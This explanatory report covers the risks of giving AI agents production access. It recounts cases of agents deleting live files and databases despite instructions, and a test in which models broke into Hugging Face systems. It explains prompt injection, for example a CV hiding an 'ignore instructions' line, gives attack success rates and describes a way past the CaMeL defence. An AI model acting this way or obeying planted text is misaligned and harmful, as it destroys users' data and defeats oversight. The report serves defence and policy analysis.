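Agents have also deleted files on individuals' computers. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that in September a Claude Code agent erased about 48,000 files in 103 seconds, although the user had told it to change only a test copy. A link between folders had led from the copy to the real files. In November, Claude deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes after the law professor William Baude asked it to renumber some pages. Baude recovered them because Dropbox had kept earlier versions where the agent could not reach them.

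The most expensive loss may have been a finished television season, which an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped weeks before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. This incident is much less well documented than the PocketOS case.

In July, OpenAI (2026) reported that during an internal test, its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

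The large American outages of November 2026, which hit airlines, banks and the National Security Agency, do not belong on this list, although AI played a part in them. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that bank executives and the agency told Congress that hurried updates had caused the failures. AI models had found so many security flaws that organisations were installing more patches at once than their systems could take. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) also traces some of the outages to faulty patches. The outages are therefore evidence about the risk of late repairs, because an organisation that has put off fixing old systems may have to fix them in a hurry, and the repair itself can stop the service.

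### What the incidents can and cannot show

Lemkin, Crane and the Claude Code user had all given instructions that should have prevented the deletions. In each case the agent still had access to the live data, so only the instructions protected it. These cases don't show how well narrow permissions work, because nobody had set any.

Amazon fairly points out that people make the same mistakes, and engineers deleted live databases by accident long before they had agents. Abdelwahab argues that agents are riskier in some ways because they work faster, often fail to recognise that a system is live, and tend to keep going after a mistake when a person would stop and ask for help. Railway has an interest in blaming the agent, but the deletion took nine seconds, which was too fast for anyone to interrupt.

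It is much harder to say how often agents cause damage. Most known cases became public because the victim published them or a journalist found a source, and companies have good reason to keep quiet about failures that customers never notice. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases of harm with no attacker involved, but Cyera sells a product for controlling agents. Even with a complete count, calculating a rate would require the number of tasks that agents had finished safely. If companies were already automating about a third of software and mathematics tasks in March, that number must be very large, and most of the work probably causes no serious harm.

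### Companies that slowed down

Businesses seldom announce that they have cancelled a project over security, so there is little public evidence of cancelled agent projects. But several companies have slowed agents down, including some with the strongest commercial reasons to hurry. After the Hugging Face incident, for example, OpenAI said it was putting strict controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity" while it waited for patches.

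Amazon's record is more mixed. Its cloud division was adding peer review. At the same time, according to internal documents that Roytburg cites from CNBC, the executive in charge of the shopping site's infrastructure told staff that the company would introduce "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. Amazon denies that it created new approval requirements for engineers who use AI. If the documents are accurate, Amazon was encouraging its developers to use AI while slowing the changes that could do the most damage.

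Companies can also let agents work quickly where mistakes are easy to correct. Abdelwahab says that agents have been building software on Railway for some time and that many customers now do most of their work through them. Railway's own agent can diagnose a failed launch and propose a correction to the code, but it must leave any destructive change for a person to review. Replit's planning mode is stricter, since the agent cannot change the software at all. Both companies still give customers an agent, but they have decided which of its actions should wait for a person.

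## What the earlier rollouts imply for agents' access

A company that wants to give an agent production access will rarely have every protection ready, so it has to decide which ones can wait. As in the earlier rollouts, whether a protection can wait depends largely on whether one party could add it later on its own, without breaking what other people have built.

| Weakness | Can the repair wait? | Reason |
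|---|---|---|
| A model that follows bad instructions too readily | Partly | The provider can improve or replace a hosted model for all its customers |
| A product that carries out deletions at once | Usually | The vendor can change the default |
| Activity logs in an awkward format | Yes, if the company keeps the logs | Software can convert old records, but nobody can recreate missing ones |
| Broad credentials that never expire | No | Copies spread, and programs come to depend on them |
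| Workflows that assume broad access | No | The company has to redesign and retest each one |
| Connection standards that don't establish who is calling | No | Every program that uses the standard has to change |
| Leaked or destroyed data | No | Nobody can take back a leak, and only a backup can undo a deletion |

A repair "can wait" if delay doesn't make it much harder, but the delay can still hurt people. Railway was able to change its deletion default for every customer, but the old default had already left car rental companies without their bookings.

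Like browser makers, companies that host models on their own computers are gatekeepers. Anthropic reports that it largely dealt with some safety problems in one model by updating the standing instructions on its Claude.ai service, a change that reached everyone who used the service. A company that builds its own agent on the same model writes its own instructions, so it would have had to make the change itself.

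Credentials are harder to fix because they belong to the customer. NIST's *Back to the Future*, by two identity specialists at the US standards agency, describes people giving agents their own passwords, or long-lived keys that work for anyone who has a copy. People often leave these keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. To cancel one, a company has to find every program that uses it. Artis, who designed a scheme for short-lived agent credentials and so has an interest, argues for acting now, while most organisations are in their first year of using agents seriously.

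An agent's broad access can become permanent when workflows come to depend on it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, gives an invented example. A company gives a purchasing agent access to its financial systems, e-mail and contracts, and checks the permissions only once. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and can change contracts and approve payments while the logs show a trusted agent at work. By then, narrowing the agent's access would risk breaking everything that relies on the agent.

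Agents also connect to other software through shared standards, such as the Model Context Protocol. In February 2026, NCCoE, a NIST centre, was still asking how a company might identify its agents in its discussion paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, told NIST that current practice frequently violates basic security principles. If a weak way of connecting becomes universal, the makers of tools and agents will have to change it together, and the need for similar coordination has held back signed domain names.

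This delay is hard to blame on missing technology. NIST points to existing methods, including one that requires the caller to prove it holds a secret key. A thief who has copied only the access token then usually can't use it.

### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives all its input as a single sequence of tokens, or pieces of text. The sequence includes the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of any e-mail, web page or file that the agent has opened. Prompt injection exploits this lack of separation. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may do so.

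In the article, which Britain's NCSC published on 8 December 2025, NCSC technical director David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which a visitor types database commands into a web form and the site runs them. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which mark the visitor's text as data so that the database never treats it as a command. A language model only predicts the next token and has no such division between data and instructions, so David C thinks prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be.

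He calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that it has authority which an outsider can trick it into misusing. His advice follows from that:

- Assume that an attacker can use any tool the agent can use.
- Limit the agent's actions with ordinary software, not with another model's judgement.
- When the agent reads text from a stranger, reduce its permissions to what that stranger would have.
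- Log failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts.

David C writes that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. He also warns that the history of SQL injection could repeat itself. Researchers described that flaw in the 1990s, but few websites had dealt with it when attacks peaked around 2010, and better defaults came only after a decade of leaks.

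Prompt injection resembles the weakness of Modbus, an industrial protocol whose controllers execute commands from any sender. In both cases a machine acts on a message without checking that its author had the right to give the order. A controller that verifies the sender's identity will reject every unproven command. Labeling text as data is less reliable because a model reads the label as more text, so it becomes less likely to follow instructions in the labeled text but still might.

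Proof of identity would not be enough to protect an agent, because an e-mail from a genuine customer can still contain an instruction that the customer has no right to give. Attackers also need less access, since they only have to write something the agent will read, while a Modbus attacker needs a route to the controller. But agents are safer in that current models ignore most planted instructions.

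### How often the attacks work

*On Task, Off Track* (2026) measured this on AgentDojo, a standard test in which agents use tools while reading material that contains planted instructions. Conventional attacks on six recent models succeeded 0% to 2.2% of the time on the first attempt. Attacks that aimed for a wrong result close to the user's real task succeeded 3.4% to 16.4% of the time on the first attempt, and 7.5% to 32.4% within three attempts. The instructions in these attacks are presumably harder to recognise because they look like part of the task. When the wrong result was harmful, the first-attempt rates were lower, at 1.4% to 5.7%.

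A model's resistance to attacks in one kind of work may not carry over to another. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) tried 140 multi-step attacks on two models browsing the web, and none worked. On a coding test, up to 100% of attacks succeeded against the same models. Saban concludes that developers have hardened their models mainly for browsing, which attackers target heavily. This is worrying for production access because coding agents are the ones companies ask to repair live systems. Newer models have since replaced both models Saban tested.

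Persistence also helps an attacker. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time on a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 99% of the time, so the model evidently resisted some attacks however often the testers tried. Anthropic reports that a later model, Mythos 5, achieved the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, the security firm that ran the Opus test.

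A good benchmark score reflects only the attacks that someone has tried. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) report that a more capable automated attacker could reliably trick models that had seemed robust on public benchmarks, including Gray Swan's. They chose random harmless actions as the attacker's goals, so a model had to ignore the instruction because of where it came from and could not pass by recognising a dangerous action. Their result, a year later and on much stronger models, supports David C's position.

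### Limiting harm whatever the model reads

Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich proposed a different approach in 2025. Their design, CaMeL, accepts that planted text may fool a model and restricts what can happen next. Suppose a user asks an agent to find some meeting notes and send a summary to a colleague:

1. A "privileged" model sees the user's request but not the notes. It writes a short program that finds the notes, has them summarised and sends the summary to the colleague.
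2. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program and operates the tools.
3. A second, "quarantined" model reads the notes and writes the summary. It has no access to tools.
4. The interpreter records where each piece of data came from and who may read it. Before each use of a tool, it checks those records against the company's rules and allows or refuses the action.

If someone plants a line telling the agent to e-mail the notes to a stranger, the line can spoil the summary, but it cannot add a step to the program. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the fourth step is also necessary because an attacker who can't change the plan may still corrupt its data, for example by altering the address to which a legitimate step sends a file.

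According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, and the agents performed about as well on their tasks as without it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) then tested it on teams of agents. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used it separately.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found a way past the defence. In their demonstration, a coordinating agent asked one agent to fetch job applicants' details from a database and another to e-mail a summary to a colleague, Julie. An instruction planted in the database passed into the coordinator's message to the e-mailing agent, which treated the whole message as trusted and also sent the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers prevented this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels,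 which reduced the share of attacks that succeeded to 0.0%. This made the agents less useful, but the loss was modest for the strongest models and tended to shrink as models improved. The tests left out the rules from the fourth step, so they measured only the effect of separating the plan from the data.

CaMeL suits tasks that someone can plan in advance. It is harder to use for repairing faults, because an engineer usually has to read the error log before deciding what to do, and outsiders can often get text into a log. The privileged model can write a plan with several branches, but it can't foresee every fault. CaMeL also does little to prevent a model's own mistakes. No attacker was involved when agents deleted the live databases of a Replit customer and PocketOS, so those companies needed limits on what the agents could delete.

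### One mistaken command

Suppose nobody can log in to an online shop's test system, and an engineer asks an agent to fix it. The agent wrongly identifies a storage volume that holds the shop's live orders as a damaged part of the test system, and sends a command to delete it.

If the agent uses a shared administrator key, the hosting service finds the key valid and deletes the orders. The log records only that an administrator did it. Several engineers and programs use the same key, so the shop first has to work out which of them was responsible. It also can't cancel the key quickly, because that would stop all the other programs that use it.

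Giving the agent a separate identity with the same permissions doesn't save the orders, but the log now records its actions under that identity, and the shop can shut it out without affecting anyone else. *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends giving each agent a short-lived identity tied to evidence such as a signature of its current code and model. The system would check the identity and the evidence whenever the agent did something critical. This would catch an agent that someone had tampered with, but not an untampered agent making a mistake.

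If the agent's permission covers only the test system and expires in an hour, the service refuses the command. The agent gets an error message, and the live orders are untouched. If the agent deletes a real test volume instead, the shop loses some time rebuilding it. The limited permission is the only one of the four protections that stops the command without anyone paying attention. It fails if the agent finds a more powerful key in a file, as happened at PocketOS, so the shop also has to clear out old keys. The agent can also still leak real customer data if the test system contains a copy of it.

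Human approval for deletions works if the person understands the request. A request to "delete the live orders volume, 40,000 records" will probably alarm the engineer, but one that gives only the volume's code number may not. NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start clicking "allow" by reflex, a habit that attackers already exploit by flooding users with login prompts. The shop should therefore require approval only for a few serious actions. The allied agencies add that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

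The last protection is a backup that is kept under a different account and that the agent has no permission to change. If the service deletes the orders, the shop restores the previous night's copy. The shop is offline for a few hours and loses up to a day of orders, though it may be able to reconstruct some of them from payment records. The backup works even if every other protection fails, but only when data has been destroyed. It would not help customers if the agent had sent their orders to a stranger.

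The four protections mostly require labour. Someone has to create the identity and the narrow permission, test the backup and be available to approve deletions. The agent will also sometimes stop because it lacks access it needs. Adding the protections before the agent starts is much easier than adding them a year later, when other programs share the administrator key.

### Official guidance and who has to follow it

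The allied agencies' advice, published in May 2026, is the strictest. It recommends that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. It also says that organisations should start small and widen access in stages, that credentials should expire when a job is finished, and that a person should approve actions such as deleting critical records. The agencies want organisations to put being able to reverse mistakes ahead of efficiency. They accept no liability for anyone who relies on the advice.

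NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026 (National Law Review, *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026) and is still working out the details. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed the August article on identity with design principles. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and ways to reduce them, with comments open until 18 December.

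NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices, mainly for companies that train or test very capable agents. It advises them to give agents only the access a task requires, to expect agents to frequently find and exploit configuration mistakes, and to keep clean copies of systems for recovery. Expecting agents to exploit such mistakes strengthens the case for removing forgotten keys before giving an agent access.

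None of these documents binds a company that uses agents, but they can still have force indirectly. The law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks often influence what supervisors expect and what buyers require. A large customer can put the advice into a contract, as the US government did with FedRAMP's rules for cloud services. Regulators can also enforce more general duties. An American bank regulator fined Capital One for failing to assess the risks of moving to the cloud, and it could presumably treat careless use of agents in the same way. Smaller companies outside regulated industries have little to constrain them beyond their own judgement and what their customers will tolerate.

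### How agents differ from cameras and controllers

Providers can change hosted agents much faster than manufacturers could change cameras. Anthropic announced new versions of its strongest models on 9 November, about ten weeks after the previous ones (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A provider can also withdraw a dangerous model overnight, without recalling millions of devices. This is a reason to worry less about flaws in the model itself, but it doesn't apply to models that companies download and run themselves.

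Agents may also make other repairs cheaper. Anthropic says that Fable and Mythos helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. If agents can find and rewrite every program that uses an old key, a company could replace its credentials for far less than one would expect from the earlier retrofits. But faster programming doesn't help much where a repair has to wait for other organisations.

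Other differences make agents more dangerous. An agent can do damage without being attacked, whereas a camera with a weak password does no harm until an attacker finds it. The agent can also do that damage faster than anyone can react, and in ways nobody planned. NIST describes agents as trying many routes to a goal, sometimes with tools or data that nobody expected them to use. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* describes a case from August 2026 in which an agent fulfilled its user's request by removing another customer from a waiting list, and could not reverse the change. Fast updates also have a drawback here, because a new model may behave differently from the one the company tested.

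Central control could lose much of its advantage once customers depend on a model. A provider can easily switch off a model while customers are experimenting with it. Once hospitals or banks have organised their work around it, switching it off would cause an outage, and the provider will hesitate, as FedRAMP's reviewers did over a Microsoft product that agencies were already using. Customers can reduce this risk by keeping staff who can do the work without the agent, as Ukraine's power companies did with engineers who could close breakers by hand.

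### The case for early, broad access

The best argument for giving agents broad access soon is that narrow access is itself a security risk. This argument does not depend on agents being inevitable. Attackers increasingly use AI, as ASD's ACSC (2026) warns, and their agents don't wait for approval. A defender's agent that can both find a flaw and patch the live system might close it in minutes, while waiting for approval leaves it open for days.

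Narrow access is also hard to get right. Nobody can list in advance everything an agent will need for an unfamiliar fault. If the official agent keeps stopping for lack of access, employees will lend it their own passwords. The agent will then have broad access, and the company will have no record of who used it. NIST similarly says that consumers will go on sharing passwords unless the secure way is also easy. A company that lets its agent do only trivial work also learns little about how the agent behaves on serious work.

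Limits slow every task, while accidents are rare. If permissions and approvals add ten minutes to each of 10,000 tasks a year, a company loses nearly 1,700 hours. With good backups, it might lose less time to an occasional deletion.

This case is strong where the company can undo the agent's mistakes and would bear the losses itself, but much weaker where other people would bear them. It is also a better argument for early access than for broad access that never expires. An agent that patches servers needs permission to install patches, but not to delete the backups. For an unfamiliar emergency, the company can grant broad access for an hour, record what the agent does and let the permission lapse. The allied agencies recommend temporary credentials of this kind for high-impact actions.

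The agencies' rule that agents should do only low-risk work is harder to defend. Taken literally, it would keep an agent from patching an important server even if an engineer could restore the old version in a minute. The agencies also advise classifying each action by its likely impact and whether someone can reverse it. That is a better test because it would let the agent install the patch but not erase the only copy of a database.
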